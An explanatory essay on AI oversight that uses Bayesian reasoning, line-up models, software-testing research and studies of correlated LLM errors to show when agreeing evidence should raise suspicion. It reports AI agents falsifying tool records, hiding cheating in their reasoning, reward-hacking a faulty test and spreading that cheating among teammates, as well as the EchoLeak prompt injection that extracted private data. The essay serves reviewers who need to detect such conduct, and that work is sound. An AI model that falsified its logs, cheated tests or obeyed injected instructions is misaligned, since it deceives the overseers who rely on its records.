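# When Unusually Strong Evidence Should Raise Suspicion in AI Oversight and Incident Review

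## What overseers are judging and how evidence can be shaped

Regulators, outside evaluators and accident investigators seldom watch an artificial intelligence (AI) system at work. They judge it afterwards from logs (records of events that a computer system makes automatically), test results, and explanations written by the developer or an AI. The reviewer, meaning the person or body doing the judging, usually gets most of this material from the subject of the review, meaning the system or organisation whose conduct is in question. Courts, statisticians and intelligence services faced the same difficulty long before there were AI systems to review, and much of their reasoning about it applies here. Agreement among sources normally supports a claim, but under some conditions it should count for very little, and occasionally it should raise suspicion.

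Suppose a firm uses an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software) to keep its accounts, and a confidential file turns up outside the firm. A reviewer receives the agent's logs, the results of the developer's safety tests, and an account of the incident that a second AI wrote from the logs. They agree in every detail: an employee sent the file by mistake, the agent never touched it, and all the times match to the second. This agreement doesn't settle the matter, because it could have come about in several ways, and only some of them give the reviewer a reason to believe the story.

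### What an incident file contains

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, trace incidents to faults in how developers built the system, the circumstances it met in use, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. They identify three kinds of record that would help an investigator in such a case tell these causes apart: activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. Under their approach, activity logs include written reasoning, the text that many agents produce while planning (also called a chain of thought), though it raises problems of its own.

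| Material | What it holds | What often stays with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions from developer and user, outside material the agent read, its outputs and actions, times and identifiers | The full version, where the incident report carries a redacted one |
| Written reasoning | The agent's plans and intermediate steps in words | Commonly all of it; public incident databases usually lack it |
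| System documentation | Exact model version, run settings, training methods, changes between versions | Training details, change records, and the access needed to re-run the incident |
| Tool information | The tools within the agent's reach, their versions and permissions, and what the agent did with them | Individual requests and replies, errors, the tool's state before and after |

A transcript is the record of a single run, including its inputs, outputs, tool use and sometimes its reasoning. For security incidents, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, also calls for records of what the agent read from or wrote to its memory, the chain of delegation back to the person or agent who started the task, and the messages agents sent one another. The paper notes that these records may come from machines running in parallel, with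 delays, mismatched clocks, and data that differ between instances, so a genuine file will often contain inconsistencies.

The evidence will often have gaps as well. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 the developer Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and normally stored nothing under its agreements with some approved customers. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that built up slowly. A missing log is therefore weak evidence of concealment. An agent's written reasoning also does not always match the process that produced its action, and Ezell and colleagues cite work in which penalising models during training for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour.

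### Who can shape the file

Evidence is shaped when someone or something with a stake in the outcome has selected, staged, altered or invented it. The AI under review is the newest possible source of such evidence, because it may write part of its own record. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents falsified some tool records, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts from that incident.

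A developer can shape the evidence without altering any of it. It decides which tests to run and which logs to keep, and it may redact what it hands over, often for good reasons such as protecting users' privacy. Ezell and colleagues add that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

Outside attackers can plant material for an agent to read. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed, let a malicious email with hidden instructions extract private data. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme may also design an attack so that it never shows up in an incident report. The resulting file could then omit the attack even if every record in it is true.

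Transcripts are long, so reviewers use an AI to analyze them. Attackers may also exploit that AI, or it may mislead the reviewer without an attacker's help. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out the latter for the AI they used.

Going through these parties one by one is worthwhile because a general caution about the source seems to do little. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) thought such a caution probably does not reduce a report's effect on an analyst's thinking at all. The book collects articles that Heuer wrote for internal use at the CIA, where deliberate deception was an everyday possibility. It suggests noting beside each item of evidence how easily someone could have concealed or faked it, and who had an incentive to do so.

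A record is authentic if it is what it is presented as, such as the unaltered output of a named machine. It is accurate if its contents are true. An authentic record can still be inaccurate. For example, a till set to the wrong date prints genuine receipts with the wrong date on them. A record's provenance, the documented history of who or what made, held and changed it, is mainly evidence about its authenticity.

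### Strong, consistent and complete evidence

The file about the leaked document seems strong, consistent and complete, three qualities that are easy to confuse. Evidence is strong when it is much more probable if a claim is true than if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* gives the example of a blood type that matches the accused. If half of the possible suspects have that type, a match is twice as probable if the accused is guilty than if they are innocent. If only a quarter have it, a match is four times as probable, so the evidence is stronger.

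Evidence is consistent when its items do not contradict one another, and complete when little that bears on the question is missing. Completeness is related to what the economist John Maynard Keynes called weight, or how far people have developed the evidence on a question. The chapter *Weight of Evidence* distinguishes weight from how strongly the evidence favours one side.

Evidence can easily have one of these properties without the others. Two network logs whose clocks differ by four minutes are inconsistent, but if both record the outgoing transfer, they are strong evidence that it happened. Fifty summaries of one log are consistent but no stronger as evidence than the log itself. A complete archive of the agent's messages might still not show whether the agent or the employee sent the file.

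People treat consistent evidence as strong evidence. Heuer describes the mind as too sensitive to the consistency of evidence and not sensitive enough to its reliability. Reports may agree only because they repeat one another or all come from a small or biased sample, and their agreement then creates an illusion of validity. Missing evidence is even harder to notice. In an experiment that Heuer recounts, researchers showed experienced mechanics a diagram with seven main branches of reasons why a car might not start, and asked them to divide 100 failures among the branches. Another group of mechanics saw the diagram with three branches removed. They should have moved all the cases from the missing branches into "other problems", but they increased that category by only half the necessary amount. Non-mechanics did worse.

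### Priors, likelihood ratios and independence

A small example makes the idea of strength exact. Someone wants to know whether a warehouse gate stood open at midnight. Experience suggests that it is open one night in five. This estimate, which comes before the evidence, is the prior; as odds it is 1 to 4. A guard who is right 80% of the time, whether the gate is open or shut, now reports that it was open. The report had a probability of 0.8 if the gate was open and 0.2 if it was shut. Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule for combining the two, a form of Bayes' theorem:

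posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The odds after the report are therefore 4 to 4, or even, so the probability that the gate was open has risen from 20% to 50%.

A second guard, just as reliable, also reports an open gate. Her written report looks the same whether she checked the gate herself or copied her colleague's entry. If she checked, her report again multiplies the odds by 4, bringing them to 4 to 1 and raising the probability from 50% to 80%. If she copied, her report would have matched her colleague's whatever the state of the gate, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

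The reports of two honest guards are related, even if the guards have never met, because both respond to the same gate. With these figures, the chance that the second guard reports it open rises from 32% to 50% once the first guard has done so. The multiplication requires that their errors be unrelated given the true state of the gate, and this is the kind of independence that matters to a reviewer. Repeated multiplication soon produces enormous confidence, so it is important to rule out a hidden failure, meaning an unnoticed fault or manipulation that makes many sources agree whatever the truth is.

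### Two reasons to discount

A reviewer may discount a file because it would look the same whatever had happened. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and it leaves the prior unchanged. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to show which illness it is. In the case of the leaked document, the second AI worked from the logs, so its account would match them whether or not they were accurate, even if nobody had lied. In the EchoLeak case, the public information that Ezell and colleagues review is consistent with Copilot failing to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's requests, and also with Copilot identifying them as malicious and complying anyway. However honest that information is, only the logs and the written reasoning could help to show which happened.

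Evidence of this kind can be very persuasive. A court convicted Sally Clark, a British woman, of murdering her two infant sons, who died in 1996 and 1998, after a paediatrician testified that the chance of two such natural deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. The figure came from multiplying 1 in 8,543 by itself, as if the deaths were independent, although genetic or environmental causes could well link them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that both children would have died whether the cause was murder or nature, so the deaths alone had a likelihood ratio of 1. The rarity of double natural death meant little without comparing it to the rarity of double murder. An appeal later overturned the verdict.

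Discounting a file because its regularity points to manipulation is more serious than setting aside uninformative evidence, which accuses no one. Analysts tend to dismiss the possibility of deception when they see no sign of it. Heuer thinks this is a mistake, because a well-planned deception should leave no signs that are easy to find. The possibility stays open until it is disproved, or at least until a systematic search finds nothing. A search can reduce the suspicion, but without one the odds of tampering stay the same. If a search would catch tampering 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing cuts those odds to 0.4 times what they were.

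Excessive agreement is one sign of shaping to look for. Suppose, with invented figures, that honest files of a certain kind agree in every detail 5% of the time and shaped files 80% of the time. Perfect agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of shaping. If one file in a hundred is shaped, perfect agreement raises the odds of shaping from 1:99 to 16:99, a probability of about 14%. That justifies a closer look but is far too low to justify an accusation. It also applies only to whether the file was shaped, not to how the leak happened, because an employee who panics may tidy up the records of an accident that was nobody's fault.

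The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the 5% figure. If all the logs used the same clock, honest files might agree to the second 95% of the time. Perfect agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.84, which is very slight evidence of honesty.

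## Calculating how much disagreement honest evidence should contain

A reviewer can often calculate how frequently honest sources should agree from how accurate each source is and how many there are. Suppose ten independent witnesses each have a 52% chance of picking out a guilty suspect. On average, about five will identify the suspect. All ten will do so in only about one case in 690, so unanimity would be very surprising. If each witness had a 99% chance instead, all ten would pick the suspect in about 90% of cases.

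In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) added the possibility of a hidden failure to this comparison. They found that, under some conditions, each additional witness who agrees makes the claim less likely.

### The line-up model

In a police line-up, a suspect stands among several people who are not under suspicion, and each witness tries to pick out the perpetrator. The model needs four numbers:

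- a is the probability that a witness at a fair line-up identifies the suspect if the suspect is guilty.
- b is the same probability if the suspect is innocent.
- c is the probability that the line-up is biased against the suspect. The bias then affects every witness.
- r is the probability that a witness at a biased line-up identifies the suspect, guilty or not.

Let half of all suspects be guilty, and let bias be equally common among the guilty and the innocent. A guilty suspect at a fair line-up then has a prior probability of (1 − c)/2, and n witnesses all identify that suspect with probability aⁿ. For an innocent suspect at a fair line-up the figures are (1 − c)/2 and bⁿ. At a biased line-up, guilty and innocent suspects each have a prior probability of c/2, and n witnesses all identify either of them with probability rⁿ. Multiplying each prior by its probability of unanimity gives the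 weight of that situation. The probability of guilt is the weight of the two guilty situations divided by the weight of all four. The halves cancel, which leaves:

P(guilty, given n unanimous identifications) = [(1 − c)aⁿ + c rⁿ] / [(1 − c)(aⁿ + bⁿ) + 2c rⁿ]

Gunn and colleagues took a and b from a 1994 experiment with simulated crimes. When the perpetrator was in the line-up, 48% of the subjects failed to identify him, so a is 0.52. When he was absent, 80% chose somebody. If they chose at random among six people, an innocent suspect had a 13.3% chance of being chosen, so b is 0.133. The other two values, r = 0.9 and c = 0.01, are assumptions. For three witnesses, the numerator is 0.1465 and the denominator is 0.1561, so the probability of guilt is 94%.

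| Unanimous witnesses | Probability of guilt if line-ups are never biased | Probability of guilt if 1% are biased | Probability that this line-up was biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 3% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% | 9% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% | 24% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 59% | 83% |
| 15 | over 99.99% | 51% | 99% |

Confidence in guilt falls because the probability of bias rises. A biased line-up produces ten identifications out of ten about 35% of the time, over 200 times as often as a fair line-up with a guilty suspect. After ten identifications, the probability of bias has risen from 1% to 83%. If the line-up is biased, the identifications carry no information about guilt, so the probability of guilt stays at 50%. In the remaining 17% of cases, the suspect is almost certainly guilty. Half of 83%, plus 17%, gives the 59% in the table.

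Some disagreement can therefore strengthen the case. If nine of the ten witnesses identify the suspect and one does not, the same assumptions give an 82% probability of guilt. If seven identify the suspect and three do not, the probability rises to 99.5%, because a biased line-up would almost never produce three dissenters, and a fair line-up with an innocent suspect would almost never produce seven identifications.

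None of this applies to very accurate sources. With a = 0.99, b = 0.01, c still at 0.01 and the worst possible hidden failure (r = 1), confidence is 98% after one source and about 99% after ten that agree. It eventually falls, but takes some 500 agreeing sources to drop to 62%. Honest sources this accurate should agree, and a reviewer who marked them down for agreeing would be throwing away good evidence.

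The reviewer therefore has to do the calculation separately for each point on which the sources agree. In the file about the leaked document, several working network logs should all record that the transfer took place, so their agreement on that point is little evidence of tampering. Timestamps that match to the second are suspicious only if the logs did not share a clock.

### When confidence falls, levels off or recovers

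Confidence falls as it does in the table only if the hidden failure produces agreement whether or not the claim is true, and does so more reliably than honest sources do. In the model, this means r must be greater than a. The ratio of rⁿ to aⁿ then grows with every witness, so biased line-ups eventually account for most unanimous results, however small c is. If r equals a, a guilty suspect is as likely to be identified unanimously in a fair line-up as in a biased one, and confidence levels off at 1/(1 + c), or about 99% when c is 1%. If r is smaller than a, confidence keeps rising towards certainty.

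The failure must also affect all the sources together. If the police instead had a separate 1% chance of error with each witness, an occasional witness would be unreliable, which would slightly change a and b, but ten identifications would still put the probability of guilt above 99.99%. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that real police might run the procedure properly for some witnesses and badly for others.

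The level at which confidence settles depends on how often the claim is true when the failure has occurred. Gunn and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical Roman-era clay pot found in Britain, which may have been made there or in Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. However, one pot in a hundred comes from a maker who added the element during production, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. As positive results accumulate, confidence in a British origin peaks after five and then falls back toward 50%, because half of the pots with the added element are British. If 80% of them were British, confidence would settle at 80%.

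This variant matters when somebody may have shaped the evidence. The line-up model assumes that bias is equally common for guilty and innocent suspects, so unanimity can return the reviewer to the prior probability of guilt but not take them below it. But an organisation with something to hide has more reason to arrange agreement among its records than one without. If, say, only 20% of arranged files came from subjects whose story was true, increasing agreement would eventually lower confidence in the story to 20%, well below even odds.

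Confidence can also recover. Gunn and colleagues consider a test that becomes much less accurate on the unusual pots but not useless. Confidence then drops as the failure becomes probable, and rises again once there are enough results for even the poor test to be informative. In the line-up example, if bias led 95% of witnesses to identify a guilty suspect and 85% to identify an innocent one, with the other numbers unchanged, confidence would reach 95% after three witnesses, fall to 79% after ten, and return to 90% after twenty. A long run of evidence from a faulty source may therefore be informative, provided that its results still depend partly on the truth.

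### Repeating a test on faulty apparatus

Sometimes confidence stops improving instead of falling. Gunn and colleagues show this with prime numbers, which many encryption systems rely on. The Rabin–Miller test uses random choices to check whether a number is prime. Each round rejects a composite (non-prime) number with a probability of at least 3/4, so a composite number survives k rounds with a probability of at most 4⁻ᵏ. After 64 rounds this bound is 2⁻¹²⁸, a risk that cryptographers commonly accept.

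The computer that runs the test can fail too. From Google's data on memory errors, Gunn and colleagues estimate that any given bit in memory has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹ of flipping in any given second. They assume that the program contains at least one bit which, if it flipped, would make the test accept every number. They find such a bit in a simpler primality test, where the machine instructions for "prime" and "not prime" differ by a single bit. If the program stays in memory for a month, the probability of this fault, p, reaches 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. The probability of accepting a composite number is then:

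4⁻ᵏ(1 − p) + p

The true risk can never be smaller than p, however many rounds the computer runs. After about 21 rounds the two sources of error are roughly equal, and nearly all of the remaining 43 rounds are wasted. The true risk is more than 2⁸⁰ times the risk calculated from the mathematics of the test alone. Better apparatus can reduce it. Memory that detects and corrects errors brings the risk back almost to 2⁻¹²⁸.

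The example assumes an adversary who supplies a composite number, so it neither needs a prior nor estimates the probability that the number is prime. It shows that repeating a test reduces errors that vary between rounds but not errors that all the rounds share. A reviewer who reads that a system passed a million checks should ask how often the checking program itself goes wrong, because that rate limits what the checks can show.

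### How far the line-up result can be trusted

The result for line-ups is much less secure. In *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, the statistician Andrew Gelman objected to a news report that as more witnesses agree, the chance that they are right falls until it is no better than a guess. Gelman found no data on actual police line-ups in the paper and suspected that its conclusion depended heavily on assuming independence. He thought the mathematics was interesting and somewhat relevant to real problems, but he was disturbed by how readily everyone assumed that it described particular real situations.

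The values of a and b come from an experiment, but nobody measured r or c, and the result is sensitive to both. If r were lower, so that a biased line-up drew 60% of witnesses to the suspect instead of 90%, ten unanimous identifications would give 96% confidence rather than 59%. If c were lower, with only one line-up in 10,000 biased, confidence would peak at over 99% after five witnesses and still be near 98% after ten. Even then, as Gunn and colleagues point out, ten identifications are slightly weaker evidence than three. The effect therefore keeps its direction over a wide range of c, but its size changes.

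The hidden failure is plausible. New Jersey warns jurors, in an instruction reproduced in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, that an officer who knows which person is the suspect may convey this to the witness, even unintentionally, making the witness more likely to pick an innocent suspect. The failure can also occur without anyone doing anything wrong because, as a commenter on Gelman's post observed, one conspicuous feature of the suspect could lead all the witnesses to the same mistake.

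But this bias comes in degrees. In the line-up study *On the advantages of using AI-generated images of filler faces*, the probability of a biased choice grows when one photograph stands out from the rest, for instance because the face has a tattoo. Gunn and colleagues know that a line-up may be slightly or grossly biased, and that the answer depends on how common each degree is. They used two levels because they lacked the data for anything finer.

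The values of a and b also vary. A more recent paper, *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, found that witnesses' confidence predicts their accuracy when a properly run line-up is the first test of their memory. High-confidence identifications stayed accurate even when the witness had seen the culprit under poor conditions, but they became much rarer. A single confident identification is therefore better evidence than the 1994 averages imply, but many of them from people who all saw the culprit briefly and in the dark would be more agreement than honest memory usually produces.

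Gunn and colleagues conclude from their model that, where a failure of this kind is possible, a body that acts once agreement passes some threshold should also set an upper threshold, beyond which it suspects the process. The accurate sources described earlier show why this cannot be a general rule. It is sound only if the reviewer has some reason to think the failure would produce more agreement than honest sources do.

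### The Talmudic rule on unanimous conviction

Gunn and colleagues think that ancient Jewish law recognised the problem. In the Talmud, the central text of rabbinic law, Rav Kahana says that if every judge of a Sanhedrin, or Jewish court, favours conviction in a capital case, the court acquits the defendant. To test the rule, Gunn and colleagues model a court of 23 judges, using a study's estimates of error rates in modern juries. If 1% of trials are biased, and a judge in a biased trial votes to convict 95% of the time, a defendant whom all 23 judges vote to convict has only a 59% probability of being guilty. With 20 votes to convict, the probability is 99%. They concede that the exact figures are unlikely to be correct, partly because judges talk to one another and so do not vote independently.

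The rule probably does not rest on such reasoning, though. The passage gives a procedural explanation, translated in Sefaria's *Unanimous Juries in Louisiana*. The judges cannot convict on the day they hear the evidence, because one of them may think of a ground for acquittal overnight. If they all already favour conviction, none of them will find one, so the delay cannot serve its purpose. Gunn and colleagues take the missing dissent to mean that evidence in the defendant's favour remains undiscovered, whereas the Talmud's explanation is about whether these judges will keep looking for it.

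Commentators have disagreed about the rule for centuries. Feldman, in *The Many Lessons of Justice Scalia's Favorite Gemara*, calls it shocking and counterintuitive, and several of the readings that Glatt (2013) collects in *The Unanimous Verdict According to the Talmud* try to make it less so. The medieval scholar Meir Abulafia noted that the word for "acquit" can also mean "send away", and concluded that the court executes the defendant at once because unanimity makes guilt certain, which is the opposite of the usual reading. In the sixteenth century, Judah Loew held that a court that has not seriously looked for innocence is not acting as a court. In the nineteenth, Zvi Hirsch Chajes argued that judges have a duty to find arguments for the other side, so a bench with no dissenters must be suspected of collusion. Others explain the rule by the spiritual purpose of punishment rather than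 by anything to do with evidence. Commentators also dispute whether the rule applies to courts of 23 judges or only to the highest court, which had 71.

Chajes's reading comes closest to the idea of a hidden failure, but it dates from some 1,300 years or more after the Talmud's oldest layers. The rule illustrates the idea well, but it is weak evidence that ancient judges had discovered the idea or that the idea works in practice.

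### Software that never fails its tests

Engineers who assess safety-critical software reached a similar result before Gunn and colleagues, and their version is closer to the work of overseeing an AI system. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, consider a system that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, and the claim that it fails on at most one demand in 1,000. The evidence is a long series of tests without a failure. A checker, which engineers call an oracle, decides whether the system responded correctly in each test, but it may itself be faulty. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that a faulty checker marks every response correct.

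In one of their examples, the assessor starts with 99.6% confidence in the claim. After the system passes all 17,921 tests, that confidence drops to 66.8%, and the probability that the checker is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%.

A faulty checker would not by itself make the system worse, so the example also assumes that a faulty checker usually accompanies a mistake in the specification, the document that says what the system should do, and that a system built to a mistaken specification is probably unreliable. The clean tests make a faulty checker more probable, which makes a mistaken specification more probable and lowers confidence in the system. The reasoning is the same as in the Roman pot example, except that here the claim is mostly false when the failure has occurred.

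Adding a second kind of favorable evidence can also lower confidence. Littlewood and Wright add formal verification, a proof that the software matches its specification. In another example, confidence starts at 80.0%. Clean tests alone raise it to 99.96% and successful verification alone raises it to 96.6%, but the two together raise it to only 96.7%. This happens because both kinds of evidence depend on the same specification, and Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that a system is certain to pass verification if the specification is wrong. With other starting beliefs, combining the evidence reduces doubt further, from 12% with either kind alone to 4.5% with both. Combining them tended to help more when doubts about the checker and doubts about the specification were less closely linked.

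Littlewood and Wright found the surprising cases by numerical search, and some of the beliefs in them look strange. They take no position on whether real experts assessing real systems would ever be in this situation. The examples show that clean results can rationally lower confidence, but not how often they do.

Later work considered a more general possibility than a faulty checker, that the tests might not be independent. A system that fails on one demand in 1,000 has about one chance in 22,000 of passing 10,000 independent tests. If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, so that the system either passes every test or fails every test, its chance of passing all 10,000 is 99.9%, and it would still be 99.9% after adding another million tests.

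Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculated the lowest confidence consistent with the beliefs an assessor states before testing. Their assessors gave a 5% probability to positive correlation, in which successes tend to follow successes. As the software passed more tests without failing, this worst-case confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that this must happen whenever the assessor gives positive correlation any probability, provided the assessor's beliefs about the failure rate are of the kind they consider. The figure is deliberately pessimistic, and the assessor's best estimate could be much higher. The decline disappears if the assessor has no doubt that the tests are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments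 Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that with independent tests, even the worst-case probability of future success rises steadily with each test passed. They also warn, based on the earlier results, that small departures from independence can make a significant difference.

Further clean tests will not solve the problem. A companion paper by Salako and Zhao (2022), *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examines ways to solve it. The most direct is to rule out explanations for a perfect record other than reliability. The test inputs may all have been easy, the program that generates them may systematically miss inputs the system cannot handle, or the checker may overlook failures. Ruling out each of these requires evidence about the testing process, which the test results cannot supply.

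Reasons to think that the system has no faults at all also help. In the line-up model, a perfect system passes every test, so its a is 1, and no hidden failure can produce agreement more reliably than that. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident beforehand that a simple reactor protection system is free of faults, and gives positive correlation a 5% probability. As clean tests accumulate, worst-case confidence rises to about 93%. It cannot go higher without some other kind of evidence, because a perfect system and a perfectly correlated series of tests would produce the same results. Littlewood and Wright prove that clean tests can never lower confidence in a claim of perfection. Salako and Zhao observe that this remedy is of little use for self-driving cars, since nobody can expect software that relies on machine learning to be free of faults.

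For such systems, a few failures can be more reassuring than none. If the tests were perfectly correlated, they would all succeed or all fail, so a mixed record rules out perfect correlation. It also shows that the checker can register a failure. Confidence can then approach certainty as successes accumulate, though each failure greatly increases the number of successes required. But if the failures are few and isolated, and the assessor began at least as confident that the tests were positively correlated as that the system had met its developers' reliability target, worst-case confidence stays at zero however long testing continues. Salako and Zhao advise such an assessor to find stronger evidence of reliability before running any tests.

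## Checking whether agreeing sources are independent

Correlation weakens the evidence from a panel of sources, just as it does for a series of tests. Suppose a developer uses ten AI graders to score how safely an agent handled a task, and all ten give it high marks. If the graders tend to make the same mistakes, a reviewer may learn little more from all ten than from one.

### What ten graders are worth

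Suppose each grader's score differs from the correct one by some error, and the errors average zero and are equally large for every grader. Let r be the correlation between any two graders' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. A reviewer who averages n scores hopes that the errors will cancel. The variance of the average, a measure of how far it tends to miss, is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one grader's score. For m unrelated graders it would be 1/m times. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of unrelated graders that the panel is worth:

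effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.6, ten graders are equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent graders. Adding more hardly helps. A hundred graders are equivalent to 1.66, and no panel can exceed 1/r, which is 1.67 here. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces ten graders to the equivalent of about five.

The formula is only an approximation. If every grader always scores two points too high, averaging does not remove the bias, and the correlation does not reflect it because it measures only how errors vary together. The formula also treats all pairs of graders alike. Nine copies of one grader plus one unrelated grader are worth 1.2 sources if the reviewer averages all ten scores, but 2 if the reviewer counts the nine copies as one.

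The formula also concerns averages, whereas reviewers often face a unanimous verdict. Suppose each grader is right 80% of the time about whether a run was safe. One grader's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4, and ten independent verdicts that agree have a combined ratio of over a million. Now suppose that in 60% of cases all ten graders share a single judgement, and in the other 40% they judge separately. The correlation is again 0.6. All ten call a safe run safe about 52% of the time and an unsafe run safe 12% of the time, so unanimity has a likelihood ratio of only 4.4. Treating the ten graders as 1.6 independent ones, as the formula does, would give about 9. If the correlation instead arose because runs varied in how hard they were to judge, one standard model with the same correlation gives about 11. A reviewer therefore needs to know why the errors coincide as well as how often.

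### How alike language models' mistakes are

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and on a hiring task. They looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right.

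| Data | Models | Items | Agreement when both were wrong | Agreement expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% |

These percentages can't be used as values of r, because they leave out how often two models err on the same question. The hiring task gives a closer estimate. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their deviations from the human rating was about 0.65. At that correlation, ten models would provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, since any mistake by the human rater affects every model's deviation and makes the models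 look more alike.

Using graders from different companies helps only a little, so having different suppliers is poor evidence of independence. On Helm, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points. Accuracy had a much larger effect, with fitted agreement rising from 60% to about 74% when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because if the answer key is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for the same correct answer. But one pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

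Correlated errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models, the resulting scores overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because the key counted shared mistakes as correct. The scores understated the accuracy of stronger models. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and judged model against known answers. They also cite concurrent work by Goel and colleagues, who used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. These measurements date from 2025, and if the trend has continued, current models' mistakes are probably at least as similar.

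### Agents that see one another's work

Models that make similar mistakes alone may become even more alike when they work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents from cheating by writing code to get around the test, but an honest agent could submit code that failed or report the test as faulty.

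When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

At those rates, unanimous cheating is far more likely than it would be if each agent decided independently. If four agents each had a separate 7% chance of cheating, all four would cheat in about one team in 42,000. If one cheats at that rate and the other three each follow 94% of the time, all four cheat in about one team in 17. This is a rough illustration, since the two rates come from slightly different instructions. But in these experiments, when all four submissions passed, all four agents had cheated, so a reviewer who took the passes as four separate confirmations would be badly wrong.

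Cheating also spread when code carried no label of approval. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In another experiment, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing another agent's cheat, even though a reviewing agent had approved only 1 of the 172 cheats.

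Agents that have no contact with each other can also fail in the same way if they receive the same instructions. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing any other agent's work. Contact can spread honesty as well as cheating. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated; a warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. Contact may therefore explain a team's agreement that a test is faulty as much as it explains a team's agreement to cheat.

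Different wording does not prove that sources are independent. In the first experiment, some agents saw a working cheat before they began, and every agent that cheated still wrote original code. A reviewer learns more from a record of what each agent read before it acted, which is one use for the message and memory logs that Pustozerova and colleagues want investigators to have. Using a new agent also helps. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. But a new copy of the same model would still have that model's usual blind spots.

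The study measured what agents did rather than what they said, so applying it to agents that report on an incident is an inference. Its first 14 experiments used a single model, all its tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The study shows that agents in contact cannot be assumed to be independent, but estimating how dependent they are requires evidence about the particular model and setting.

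### Agreement on an improbable detail

Contact between sources matters because agreement is persuasive only when people who are wrong would be likely to contradict one another. The philosopher C. I. Lewis made this argument in 1946, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes. Lewis imagined rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may be weak evidence, but false witnesses could tell so many different stories that they would hardly ever tell the same one.

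Suppose somebody opened one of 1,000 lockers, and two witnesses each have a 10% chance of knowing which one. A witness who doesn't know names a locker at random. If one witness names locker 417, the probability that it is the right locker is about 10%. If the other independently names it too, the probability rises to 93%. With only ten lockers, the same agreement would raise it to 33%, because two people guessing would name the same locker more often. A claim about one of 1,000 lockers therefore starts out less probable than a claim about one of ten, but ends up more probable once both witnesses agree. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, discuss this pattern as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

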